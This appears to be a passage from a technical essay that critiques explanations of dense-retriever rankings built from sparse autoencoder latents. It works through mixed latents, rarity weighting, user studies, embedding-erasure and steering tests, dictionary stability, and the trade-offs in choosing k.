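$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j v_j\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j) + \mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{e}_x$$

This sum has one term per document latent, so about 32, and each includes that latent's cross terms. The first part, $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, is the same for every document, so only the document's reconstruction error remains unexplained. A latent can have a large term even if it is inactive on the query. Cai and colleagues make the same point about documents, where an activation of zero does not mean that the embedding is orthogonal to the latent's decoder direction.

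### A film-awards page for a flu query

An invented example shows how a mixed latent misleads. Latent A activates on health, climate and entertainment, but its label is "health" because the passages that activated it most strongly in the label-writer's sample were all about health. Latent B activates only on flu. A query about flu activates both.

| Text | Latent A, "health" | Latent B, "influenza" | Score if A and B are at right angles | Score if their dot product is 0.2 |
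|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu query | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
| Vaccine page | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Film-awards page | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

With the directions at right angles, the vaccine page scores $0.5\times0.3 + 0.4\times0.5 = 0.35$ and the awards page scores $0.5\times0.9 = 0.45$. The awards page ranks higher, and the only latent it shares with the query is A. If A is labelled "health", a reader of the explanation will see a strong match on that label and conclude that the page has medical content. If A were labelled "health, climate and entertainment", the reader would at least suspect that something had gone wrong.

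If the two directions have a dot product of 0.2, the awards page gains $0.4\times0.9\times0.2 = 0.072$, or 14% of its new score, because latent B in the query overlaps with latent A in the page. A list of shared latents cannot include this gain, since latent B is inactive on the page. The vaccine page gains 0.074 from its two cross terms, so the order stays the same in this case.

These scores leave out the reconstruction error, which matters a great deal when a latent is mixed because the dictionary has too few latents. In the earlier example, where one latent covers three topics with a cosine of 0.6 between any two, every passage activates it at 0.86. For a health query, the latent contributes 0.73 to the score of a health page and 0.73 to the score of an entertainment page. The retriever's real scores are 1.0 and 0.6, so the 0.4 difference between the pages comes entirely from the error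 term, which has no label.

So a mixed latent in an explanation does not show that the retriever confused the topics. One should first compare the rebuilt score with the real one for both pages. If the awards page ranks first only with rebuilt embeddings, the mistake comes from the dictionary. If it also ranks first with the original embeddings, the retriever made a real mistake, and latent A may help to explain it. The dictionary's errors can be large enough to matter. In the SimLM dictionary at $k=32$, the normalised squared error is 19%, so the missing part of an embedding is typically 0.44 times as long as the embedding's distance from the average.

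A published medical example avoids this complication. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) ranked passages by the cosine between the query's and each passage's latent activations, so the shared latents make up the entire score. This ranking is not the one the underlying embedding model would produce. For the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", they compared the first-ranked passage, which was relevant, with the sixth-ranked, which was not, and listed the four latents whose activations differed most between the two.

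Three of the labels make sense: "quality of life", "kidney stones" and "kidney disease". The other latent, labelled "pandemic impact", is active on the query at 0.226 and on the relevant passage at 0.139, although the quoted text of neither mentions a pandemic. Bouchacourt and Brison's method generated the label from only five passages and five queries. The latent probably responds to how an illness affects people's lives, and COVID-19 may have been the most common example.

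The pandemic latent contributes $0.226\times0.139$, or about 0.03, to the relevant passage's score. The four latents together contribute 0.59, which Bouchacourt and Brison give as 77% of the score, so the full score is about 0.77 and the pandemic latent supplies 4% of it. The irrelevant passage scores about 0.56 and doesn't activate this latent, so the latent accounts for roughly 15% of the gap between the two passages. A reader who trusted the label would think that the ranking depended partly on COVID-19.

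Another of their examples shows how a good explanation can help diagnose a ranking error. The query asks which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need and how often. A passage about acne patients ranks fourth, while the passage with the answer ranks 23rd. The latents "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favour the acne passage, and only "infant health" favours the correct one, which describes the blood tests and their schedule without using the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". This explanation is plausible and suggests that the ranking gives too little weight to the patient group.

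Even so, the four latents account for 53% of the acne passage's score but only 35% of the correct passage's score, most of which comes from latents that the example leaves out. Bouchacourt and Brison helpfully report these shares, whereas Park and colleagues and Cai and colleagues list the latents in their case studies without saying how much of the score those latents explain.

### Weighting latents by rarity

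The rarity weight by which Park and colleagues multiply each activation comes from keyword search. For a collection of $|D|$ passages, of which $n_i$ activate latent $i$, the weight is

$$\text{idf}(i) = \log\frac{|D|}{1+n_i}$$

In the passage on 1960s prices, this weighting reorders the list almost completely. Latent 8033, for definitions, falls from 4.94 to 0.00 because it fires on practically every passage, which makes its weight the logarithm of roughly 1, or about 0. Latent 8983, for 1960s prices, rises from 0.90 to 5.80 and ranks first. Latent 20216, for the culture and fashion of the 1960s and 1970s, rises from 0.30 to 1.58.

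The new list describes the passage much better, but SimLM doesn't apply these weights when it computes a score. If a query activated latents 8033 and 8983 as strongly as this passage does, latent 8033 would contribute about 24 to the dot product and latent 8983 about 0.8. The weighting hides latent 8033's contribution from the reader.

Hiding latent 8033 is harmless if it has the same activation on every passage, because it then raises all the scores equally and does not affect the ranking. In that case it acts like the fixed vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, and the two may partly cancel out. But a latent that fires on every passage can still fire more strongly on some than on others. If latent 8033 fires at 5.0 on one passage and at 4.5 on another, and its query activation is 4.94, it changes the difference between their scores by about 2.5 points, three times the contribution of the latent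 for 1960s prices. The latent would then affect the ranking, but the explanation would show it as 0.00.

A safer correction for a ranking is to subtract each latent's average activation over the collection, $\bar v_j$, and to report

$$(v_j - \bar v_j)\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$$

For any query, subtracting each latent's average changes the total by the same amount for every document, so the ranking stays the same. A constant latent drops out, a frequent latent that varies keeps its real influence, and a rare latent hardly changes because its average is close to zero. The disadvantage is that a vague latent can stay at the top of the list, though it belongs there if it really did decide the ranking.

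Rarity weighting helps even less with mixed latents. Suppose three unrelated topics each occur in one passage in 600 and share a latent. The latent fires on one passage in 200, so its weight is 5.3, only 17% below the 6.4 of a latent with just one of the topics. If latent A in the flu example had a weight of 5.3 and latent B a weight of 6.4, the awards page would still score higher, by about 2.4 to 2.1.

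Park and colleagues also ranked passages with a formula that uses rarity weights, limits the effect of very strong activations, and adjusts for a passage's total activation. At $k=32$, this reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.343, compared with 0.274 for the plain products of shared latents and 0.328 for the rebuilt embeddings. The weighted latents are therefore more useful for search, but the improvement is not evidence that they describe how SimLM ranks.

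In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed latents for each token, added them up over the text and scored them with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that includes a rarity weight. For both single-vector retrievers they tested, this ranked documents better than the retriever's own cosine. A scoring method that beats the retriever must differ from it on many rankings, so an explanation based on that method may give good reasons for a document to rank high that are not why the retriever ranked it there.

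### What readers can predict from the labels

Park and colleagues tested their explanations on six machine learning graduate students who had not co-written the paper. The students did two tasks using the labels and rarity-weighted activations from the SimLM dictionary.

In the passage identification task, a student saw the latents of one MS MARCO passage and had to pick that passage out of ten. The other nine were random passages from the collection. Over 600 trials, the students chose correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

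Random passages make this task easy. MS MARCO covers so many subjects that a single specific and correct label is usually enough to find the target, however bad the other labels are. The published example lists about 20 latents. If a student recognises the target whenever at least one of 20 labels is specific and correct, and guesses otherwise, only 13% of the labels have to be specific and correct to reach 94%. (This assumes that good labels are spread independently over the passages.)

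The published example is much like this. The target passage is the string of "how to cure" searches mentioned earlier, one of which is about a sunburnt forehead. The strongest label mentions foreheads, which is enough to reject the passages on volcanoes, pizza and San Jose. Lower-ranked labels mention bearded dragons, llamas, property foreclosure and the town of Reston. Some of the latents behind them may respond to pieces of words, since the passage also contains "foreskin" and "restylane". These labels are useless as explanations of the passage, but they wouldn't stop anyone from passing the test.

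These bad labels would matter if the distractors were harder. If the other nine passages were also about cures for skin problems, or also activated the forehead latent, the student would need several accurate labels to find the target. A test of mixed latents in particular could use distractors that activate the same latent as the target, but for a different reason. For latent A from the flu example, the target could be a page on health and a distractor could be a page on film awards.

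The ranking task is closer to the purpose of an explanation. A student saw a query and two passages, with their latents and activations, and predicted which passage SimLM had ranked higher. Park and colleagues used 600 pairs from the TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020 test queries. Students were right 90.3% of the time when both passages were relevant and in SimLM's top 1,000, and 93.8% of the time when one relevant passage was in the top 1,000 and the other was not, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the two results is small enough to be chance.

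These numbers are hard to interpret because the students could also read the passages. SimLM is a good retriever, so a student could often predict SimLM's ranking by picking the passage that better answers the query, without looking at the latents. Park and colleagues report no control group that saw only the texts.

The study did, however, include a setting in which an irrelevant passage was in the top 1,000 and a relevant one was not, so choosing by relevance would usually give the wrong answer. The students were still right 92.1% of the time. This is the best evidence in the study that the latents help people predict the retriever's behaviour.

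The students' task is weaker evidence for the labels. The display highlighted the latents that each passage shared with the query and gave their activations, so a student could compare the numbers and ignore the words. In the published example, the strongest latent for the query "how is the weather in jamaica" is "year-round tropical warm humid climate", at 13.24. One passage activates this latent at 9.29 and the other at 3.65, so the numbers favor the first passage regardless of the label. A mixed latent with a wrong label would identify the passage just as well. Repeating the task with the labels swapped between latents and the numbers unchanged would show whether the students needed the labels.

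Bouchacourt and Brison ran a small test in which the labels did matter. Five medical experts saw a latent's description and an excerpt, and judged whether the excerpt would activate the latent. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 excerpts. But the 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Over the wider set of latents, a language model's predictions from the same kind of description correlated with the actual activations at only 0.44 on average. The expert result therefore shows that the best labels are good, but it doesn't cover doubtful ones like "pandemic impact".

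### The failed query on pathogens

Park and colleagues also use latents to explain a search that went wrong. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM gave a high rank to a passage on how organisms defend themselves against pathogens. The correct passage, which explains that viruses need a living host to replicate, did not make the top 1,000.

Their explanation is that the incorrect passage shares latent 8442, "Immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle", with the query, and that the correct passage activates latent 10944, which is about viruses needing host cells, but the query does not. This is plausible given the texts, but it doesn't match the activations printed with it.

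Multiplying the query's activation by the passage's for each shared latent, then adding the products, gives a rough score for the passage. The incorrect passage scores 29.4, with 14.8 from the pathogen latent, 9.8 from the immune-system latent and 4.8 from a latent for single-celled organisms. The correct passage scores 34.5, with 19.0 from the pathogen latent and 15.5 from latent 11271, "Living as active state or ongoing condition". A student in the ranking task who relied on these scores would have ranked the correct passage higher, the opposite of SimLM's ranking.

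Another pair of latents might resolve this. The query activates latent 4166 at 2.01, and the incorrect passage activates latent 8306 at 3.86. Both have the label "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". If one of the two latent numbers is a misprint and they are the same latent, it adds 7.8 to the incorrect passage, which then scores higher, 37.2 to 34.5. If they are separate latents with similar directions, the pair is a cross term, and a cosine above about 0.66 between them would reverse the order. In either case, a vague latent about definitions would determine which passage ranks higher, and the published explanation doesn't mention it.

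This arithmetic is only a rough check. The printed activations already include the rarity weights, so multiplying them applies each weight twice. The calculation also omits the error terms, and latents further down the lists could change both totals. A calculation from the original embeddings and the decoder directions would settle the question, because the term $v_j\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$ needs no rarity weight and includes the overlap between latents 4166 and 8306. Without it, the immune system explanation is a plausible guess that nobody has checked against the score.

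### Geometry matches explained by their style

Vague latents harm an explanation most when it lists no other latents. Cai and colleagues give four examples, including the one about Marx's theory of profit, in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder produces such explanations. They chose the examples to show the advantage of their own method, so the examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

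Two of them are geometry problems. One is the circle match explained only by "Step-by-step guides for technical tasks". In the other, the query gives the area of a pentagon built from reflected points and asks for the sum of two coordinates, while the document finds the area of a hexagon from its corners' coordinates. These problems have much in common, but the explanation is "Systematic problem-solving with step-by-step logic". For the same pair, *Xetrieval* lists "Coordinate representations of polygons", a latent in its own dictionary that is active on the document's original embedding.

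The example on software interfaces is slightly better. A programmer wants to write a controller that reads the state of all of a robot's joints, and the document is a code review that suggests a change to the same kind of interface. The shared latents are "Step-by-step tech how-to guides with specific instructions and links" and "Code reviews with technical feedback and suggestions". Both narrow the subject to technical material, but neither is about robots or interfaces.

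These latents probably don't make up much of the score. Each text has up to 256 active latents, so each match has up to 65,536 pairs of latents. If the two geometry texts share only one latent, all the other pairs are cross terms, and the explanation covers a tiny part of the calculation. If they share more and the table shows only a selection, the missing latents might include one for circles. Cai and colleagues mark each latent as active or inactive but give no activation values for these examples, so readers can't tell how much the step-by-step latent contributed.

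A comparison with a lower-ranked document would show whether the vague latent helps explain the ranking. For the circle problem, one could compare the geometry solution with a step-by-step guide to installing software by computing $v_j\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j)$ for every latent active on either document. If the step-by-step latent contributes about as much to the guide as to the solution, it cannot be why the solution ranks higher. The latents with the largest differences are better candidates, even if they are inactive on the query. If no latent shows a clear difference, the reason for the ranking probably lies in the document's reconstruction error, and labels from this dictionary will not explain it.

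## Checking an explanation by editing the embedding

If a score depends on the latents in an explanation, removing their directions from the document's embedding should lower the score. If the score hardly changes, the explanation uses the wrong latents. If it falls, the directions do affect the score, but their labels could still be wrong.

### Erasing or keeping part of a document

Cai and colleagues make two edits to the document's original embedding and leave the query unchanged. Both start by finding the part of the embedding that lies along the decoder directions of a chosen set of latents, $S$. For any vector $\mathbf{u}$, this part is a weighted sum of the directions:

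$$\Pi_S(\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{i\in S} c_i\,\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad \mathbf{c} = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{p}$$

The list $\mathbf{p}$ holds the dot product of $\mathbf{u}$ with each direction, the matrix $G$ holds the dot products of the directions with one another, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse corrects for overlap, so anything two directions share counts only once. The constant $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ keeps the inverse computable when two directions nearly coincide. For a single latent, the formula reduces to $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{w}$.

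One edit erases this part of the document and the other keeps only this part:

$$\text{erase: } \mathbf{x} - \Pi_S(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) \qquad\qquad \text{keep: } \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \Pi_S(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})$$

Cai and colleagues then rescale the result to length 1 and compute its cosine with the query. Because they edit the original embedding rather than the rebuilt one, a drop in the cosine after erasure is a change in the retriever's own score.

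Erasing a latent can remove more from an embedding than the latent's activation. In the flu example, latents A and B have a dot product of 0.2, and the vaccine page activates A at 0.3. The page's embedding has a component of 0.4 along A because B adds another 0.1, and erasing A removes all 0.4.

For each query, Cai and colleagues sampled up to four documents from the top 32. They counted the latents that the query and document shared under a plain sparse autoencoder, then chose the same number of shared Xetrieval latents, taking those with the strongest joint activation. As a control, they used Xetrieval latents that were active on the document but not shared with the query.

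Erasing the shared latents lowered the average cosine on all seven collections, including the tweets of Signal-1M, and keeping only the shared latents raised it. Both changes were larger for Xetrieval than for the plain sparse autoencoder. In the control, erasing the unshared latents raised the average cosine, and keeping only those latents lowered it.

The difference between the two methods is partly a result of selection. If a plain sparse autoencoder finds one shared latent and Xetrieval finds four, the comparison uses one latent from each method, but Xetrieval's is the strongest of four.

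The control's result follows from geometry. Suppose a document has a component of 0.6 in the query's direction and 0.8 at right angles to it, so the cosine is 0.6. Keeping only the first component, or erasing the second, raises the cosine to 1. Erasing the first, or keeping only the second, lowers it to 0. Any latents along which the query and document agree will produce this pattern, whatever they represent.

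The rise after keeping only the shared latents may also come partly from $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$, which stays in the edited embedding. If two random texts have a cosine of 0.7, the average embedding has a cosine of about 0.84 ($\sqrt{0.7}$) with each. If $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is close to that average, replacing a document's embedding with $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ alone would raise a score of 0.80 without keeping any latents. The fall in the control shows that the choice of latents matters, but an edit that keeps no latents would be a better baseline for the size of the rise.

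### Why the edits leave the label untested

Neither edit uses a label, so relabeling a latent from "health" to "medieval castles" would not change how much erasing it lowers the score. Erasing a mixed latent therefore lowers the score of any match that relies on its direction, whether or not the label describes the match.

In the flu example, the mixed latent A is labeled "health". Erasing it lowers the dot-product score of the vaccine page by 0.23 and that of the film-awards page by 0.52. The film-awards page is not about health but has the larger drop, so a large drop is not evidence that the label is correct.

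The same is true of vague latents. Erasing the latent for step-by-step guides may well lower the score of the two circle problems, but its label would still explain the match poorly.

Erasing a single latent also adds little to the arithmetic of the previous section. In a language model, an edit passes through later layers, and its effect is hard to predict. A retriever only takes a dot product or cosine after computing its embeddings, so erasing one latent lowers the dot product by exactly

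$$\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})\big)\,(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

Anyone with the embeddings can compute this without making the edit. Erasing several latents together is more informative, because it shows how much the score depends on everything they cover, without counting overlaps twice. But Cai and colleagues erase each set as a whole, so one strong latent could cause most of the drop while the others in the explanation have no effect.

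### An edit that tests the label

Testing the label "health" requires comparing the edit's effect across topics. The tester could collect 50 relevant query–document pairs on each of health, climate and entertainment, plus 50 on a topic the latent is not suspected of covering, such as cooking. The four groups should have similar document lengths, writing styles and starting scores. The tester should choose the pairs by subject, without looking at the latent's activations, because the score is nearly certain to drop when the query and document both activate the latent. The tester then erases only this latent from every document's embedding and compares the average drop in score for each group.

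The expected results are easy to calculate for the earlier example, in which any two topics have a cosine of 0.6 because their passages share an explanatory style. For simplicity, suppose each query has the same embedding as its document, $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is zero and the score is a dot product. The drop is then the square of the dot product between the topic's direction and the latent's.

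| Pairs | Drop for a clean health latent | Drop for a latent covering three topics | Drop for a style latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Climate | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Entertainment | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Cooking | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Erasing even the clean health latent lowers the scores of climate pairs, because it also removes some of the shared style. A drop on climate pairs is therefore not enough to show that a latent is mixed, and must be compared with the drop on cooking pairs. If only the health scores drop more than the cooking scores, the health label is right. If the health, climate and entertainment scores all drop more than the cooking scores, the latent is mixed. If all four drop equally, the latent represents something that all the texts share.

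This test differs from the detection score because it measures how much the latent affects the retriever's scores. A latent labelled "health" might also fire on many climate passages, but so weakly that erasing it hardly changes their scores. The label would then get a poor detection score but still be good enough for explaining rankings. Cai and colleagues report only the average change for each collection, which hides any differences between topics.

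### Steering a search

Steering means editing a query or document to change the search results. It comes closer to testing a label, because someone who raises a latent labelled "health" expects more documents about health. O'Neill and colleagues point out that raising a latent's activation by $\delta$ before decoding is the same as adding $\delta\mathbf{w}$ to the rebuilt embedding. For a query embedding, this changes every document's dot-product score by $\delta\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})$. With a mixed latent, documents about rainfall and television therefore rise along with those about blood pressure.

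Kang and colleagues steered queries that have two kinds of answer. For the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?", raising a latent for employment by 0.5 increased the number of related documents in the top five from two to three, and raising a latent for learning increased it from three to five. Across their published examples, which cover five such queries and ten latents, the total number of related documents rose from 16 to 39 out of 50. One latent, described as "energy, transformation, healing, vitality, balance", had no effect, and none of the top five documents were related to it before or after steering.

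These examples show that steering can work, but Kang and colleagues measure its effect only on documents related to the chosen latent. Strengthening one latent, "health, nutrition, immune, disease, metabolism", increased the number of related documents from two to three for a question on how infectious diseases spread. The same latent is among the most active for queries about prisms in eyeglasses and the characteristics of eucalyptus, so strengthening it might also favour documents on those subjects.

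In a larger test, researchers raised the query's strongest latent in the documents known to be relevant. At the highest setting, the mean reciprocal rank reached 1.0, so a relevant document came first for every query. However, raising almost any latent that the query activates in only the relevant documents would improve their ranking, so this result does not show whether the labels are correct.

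The 2024 experiment by O'Neill and colleagues used the latents' labels. They took 50 literature-search queries in astronomy and 50 in machine learning. For each query, they set one active latent to zero and raised an unrelated one to a value between 0 and 5. A language model compared the ten results from before and after the edit, and chose from five labels which latent had gone up or down. For comparison, another language model made the same change by rewriting the query in words. When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the first model was right about 20% more often with the latent edits than with the rewritten queries. *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, a workshop paper on this work by Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, reports an advantage of about 10% for a given similarity to the original query.

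This is evidence that good labels predict the effects of steering, because O'Neill and colleagues used only latents whose labels had scored above 0.9 on both measures. A mixed latent could still pass the test. If raising it brought in papers on three topics, a judge who recognised one of them among the five labels would choose correctly, and missing the other two would not count against the label.

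O'Neill and colleagues noticed that strong edits often changed the meaning of a query in unintended ways and activated related latents. This is not surprising, since a value of 5 is roughly 40 to 90 times the mean activation in their three main dictionaries (0.05 to 0.13). They tried to limit the problem by adjusting all the latents until decoding and re-encoding them gave the intended activations. This brought the activations closer to the target when they switched a latent on, but not when they switched one off. The procedure measures unwanted changes in other latents, but they did not measure how many documents on unrelated topics entered the results.

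*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* gives four examples in which setting one query latent to zero changed the search results. The searches used e5-large-v2 on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. When the "Industrial Safety" latent was set to zero, the top result for a query on safety guidelines for machinery operators fell to ninth, and sentences on rules and permits moved up. The paper describes the edit as leaving other parts of the meaning unaffected, but contains no measurement of this.

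The examples give some reason for doubt. When the latent for jumping was set to zero, a sentence about the world record holder in the long jump stayed in fourth place. When the latent for climate change awareness was set to zero, a sentence about a Swedish environmental tax moved into the top five. In all three examples with published scores, the top five results after the edit had higher cosine similarities than the original top five. One possible reason is that the edited query is a rebuilt embedding, which may lie closer to the average text. If the original results came from the untouched embedding, some of the change is due to the rebuilding. Searching with the rebuilt query before setting any latent to zero would separate the effect of rebuilding from the effect of the edit.

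The same dictionary contains a latent for the word "Ajax" that fires on a football club, a warship and a Greek hero. Setting it to zero to remove ships from a search about the football club would also weaken the match with the club, as the latent's accurate label suggests.

Cai and colleagues tested steering on whole collections. They used 30% of the queries to find latents that were active in both the query and the document more often when the document was relevant. They multiplied the activations of the top 256 or 1,024 latents by a factor between 0 and 2 and tested the effect on the remaining queries. Weakening these latents made the search results worse on most collections, and strengthening them maintained or improved the results. Strengthening the same number of other latents made the results worse. Signal-1M was the only exception, even though erasing and keeping shared latents in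 individual pairs had worked there.

Cai and colleagues' way of choosing latents may favour mixed ones. They score a latent by counting the relevant pairs in which it is active and subtracting the non-relevant ones, without adjusting for how often it fires. For example, a clean latent active in 20 relevant pairs and 5 non-relevant pairs would score 15. A latent that covers three such topics would score 45, unless the non-relevant pairs include many matches between one of its topics and another. If strengthening the mixed latent improved search results, that would again show that the direction is useful, but not that it has one meaning. They measure overall search quality for each collection, so gains on one topic could hide losses on another.

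A direct test of side effects would apply the same edit to 100 queries on unrelated subjects and count how many of their top ten results change. Adding a random vector of the same length would provide a baseline. For the query the edit is meant to improve, the tester should also record the subject of every document that enters the top ten, because counting only health documents would miss new pages about rainfall or television.

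### Repeating the explanation with another dictionary

If an explanation describes the retriever, a second dictionary trained on the same embeddings should give a similar explanation. The easiest way to check this is to train again with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting weights.

Results from language models are discouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. If each of the five latents in an explanation had an independent 30% chance of returning with a new seed, 1.5 would return on average, and all five would return only about once in 400 attempts. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than those trained with an activation penalty, even at the same sparsity.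 The dictionary of Cai and colleagues also uses TopK, which is a reason to repeat the test on retrieval embeddings, where the share could be higher or lower.

The latents that matter most may be more likely to reappear. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several language models, dictionary sizes and types of sparse autoencoder. They found that stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents had little individual effect, and most were rare and responded to the surface form of the text. Some of the latents that track a particular word in a retriever might fit this description.

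They also found that unstable latents reflect a structure that recurs across dictionaries. Two dictionaries can cover the same small space with different directions. Suppose one dictionary explains a match with "influenza" and "vaccination", and another with "seasonal illness" and "preventive medicine". None of the latents would match, but each pair might cover almost the same part of the document's embedding.

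To check this, the tester uses the projection formula to compute $\Pi_S(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}})$ with the shared latents of each dictionary, then takes the cosine between the two results. A high cosine means that both explanations rely on the same part of the embedding, even if they divide it differently. The baseline should use the same number of latents, chosen from those active on the document but not on the query, because large sets overlap by chance. In 768 dimensions, 32 random directions cover about 4% of a vector's squared length on average, and 256 cover a third.

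Changing the training texts is a harder test. O'Neill and colleagues compared their astronomy and machine learning dictionaries, which used the same embedding model, and found that most latents had no close counterpart in the other dictionary. Eight latents about machine learning in the astronomy dictionary were a partial exception, with an average cosine of 0.59 to their nearest counterparts. Giving them their counterparts' labels lowered the label score by only 0.07 on average, so those labels fit quite well.

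But they also found ten pairs of latents with almost identical directions (cosine similarity above 0.95) and very different labels. One pair was labelled "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in astronomy and "Subgraphs and their representations" in machine learning. The shared direction may represent parts within a larger structure, or only the prefix "sub". In either case, repeating only the erasure test would show the same direction affecting the score in both dictionaries, but the label would still depend on the papers used to write it.

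An explanation can also change when the dictionary stays the same and only the wording changes. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied this in language models using 200 sequences of phrases in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, such as "shovel" followed by "yellow shovel". They recorded which latents were active on the noun. Typically, 20–60% of the original latents became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Adding an adjective therefore did not simply add its latents to the noun's.

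Bolik and colleagues used existing dictionaries for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and for GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so some of the information may have remained in the model after those latents stopped being active. They did not retrain any dictionaries or test a retriever, and adding an adjective may change a passage embedding less than it changes a noun's vector.

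Their result is still a good reason to try the same check on a retriever. The tester can write ten versions of a query with the same meaning, such as "side effects of the flu vaccine" and "flu jab side effects", and list the latents that each version shares with the same document. With a TopK dictionary, some turnover is unavoidable because each newly active latent has to replace another. If a latent appears for only two of the ten versions while the document's score stays nearly constant, the score probably does not depend on that latent being active, so an explanation should not give it as the main reason for the match.

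## Reducing the mixing and what each remedy costs

When an explanation depends on a mixed or vague latent, one can train a different dictionary, switch to a different retriever, or keep both and describe the latent more accurately. Training a dictionary takes less work than labelling it. Park and colleagues trained each SimLM dictionary in about 350 minutes on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Every new dictionary needs new labels, and with 30 passages of up to 144 tokens for each of 24,576 latents, the label-writer may have to read as many as 106 million tokens.

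### Fewer active latents

The simplest change is to lower $k$. Park and colleagues measured how this affects the intrusion test, the reconstruction error and search with rebuilt embeddings instead of the originals. Their main search measure is mean reciprocal rank with a cut-off at ten (MRR@10), which counts a query as 0 if its correct passage is not in the top ten. For example, three queries whose correct passages come first, fourth and thirtieth have an MRR@10 of $(1+0.25+0)/3 \approx 0.42$.

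| $k$ | Intrusion accuracy | Normalised reconstruction error | MRR@10 | Correct passages in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.859 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 96.4% |
| 48 | 0.829 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 96.8% |
| 64 | 0.808 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 97.3% |
| 128 | 0.764 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 98.0% |
| Original SimLM | | | 0.411 | 98.6% |

The dictionary with the clearest latents, at $k=32$, reconstructs SimLM's embeddings least faithfully. Its rebuilt embeddings keep 80% of the original MRR@10, compared with 90% at $k=128$. No value in between stands out as the best. Raising $k$ from 32 to 48 gains 0.0033 of MRR@10 for each percentage point of intrusion accuracy lost, and raising it from 64 to 128 gains 0.0055.

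The damage is mostly to the fine ordering, since nearly all the correct passages stay in the top 1,000 even at $k=32$. The rebuilt embeddings seem to keep a passage's general subject but lose some of what separates it from other passages on that subject. This dictionary therefore probably explains why a flu page ranks above a film-awards page more reliably than why one flu page ranks above another.

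Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, found a similar conflict in topic modelling, which sorts documents by topic instead of ranking them. They trained dictionaries of 2,048 latents on newsgroup posts and had a language model use each latent's label to predict which of 60 posts activated it. They scored the predictions by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. Raising $k$ from 8 to 32 cut the share of latents scoring at least 0.80 from 35% to 14%, but topics inferred from the latents matched the real newsgroups better, with F1 rising from 0.56 to 0.66.

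Joh and Yu recommend starting with a $k$ of 4 or 8 and raising it only if the latents are too few or too coarse. This is sensible for exploring a collection but risky for explaining scores. Kang and colleagues tested MiniCPM, whose embeddings have three times as many dimensions as those of the retriever BGE, and found that shared latents at $k=32$ reached a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.191, about half of MiniCPM's own 0.377.

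It is also unclear whether a smaller $k$ reduces mixing. A mixed latent can pass the intrusion test, so the higher accuracy at $k=32$ may mostly reflect fewer vague latents. A small $k$ also favors latents that can replace two others, such as one for news roundups that cover several topics. A reasonable compromise is to write the explanation with the $k=32$ dictionary and then check whether that dictionary ranks the two documents in the same order as the retriever. If it doesn't and the $k=128$ dictionary does, the $k=128$ latents are the better evidence for that pair, despite their lower accuracy on the intrusion test.

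### A larger dictionary

If a latent mixes topics because the dictionary has too few latents, adding more should help. A latent for health, climate and entertainment could split into three, one for each topic. This is called feature splitting, and it goes further as the dictionary grows. A larger dictionary may divide health into blood pressure and flu, and then flu into flu in children and flu vaccines. A query about children with flu and a page about flu vaccines might then share no latent, although both are about flu.

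*A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting in language models by training a classifier to recognise a known property from one latent, then from two, and counting a jump in accuracy as a split. The second latent helped a great deal for words beginning with "L" but made little difference for "N". Splitting was more common in sparser dictionaries. The same test would work on a retriever, given passages with known topics.

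Absorption, where a broad latent stays off because a narrower latent's direction already includes it, is more harmful to explanations of ranking. Let $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{f}$ be perpendicular unit vectors for health and influenza. A flu page has the embedding $\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{f}$. With one latent for each direction, reconstructing this embedding takes two active latents. If the flu latent instead has the direction $(\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{f})/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct the embedding alone, at an activation of about 1.41, and the health latent stays off.

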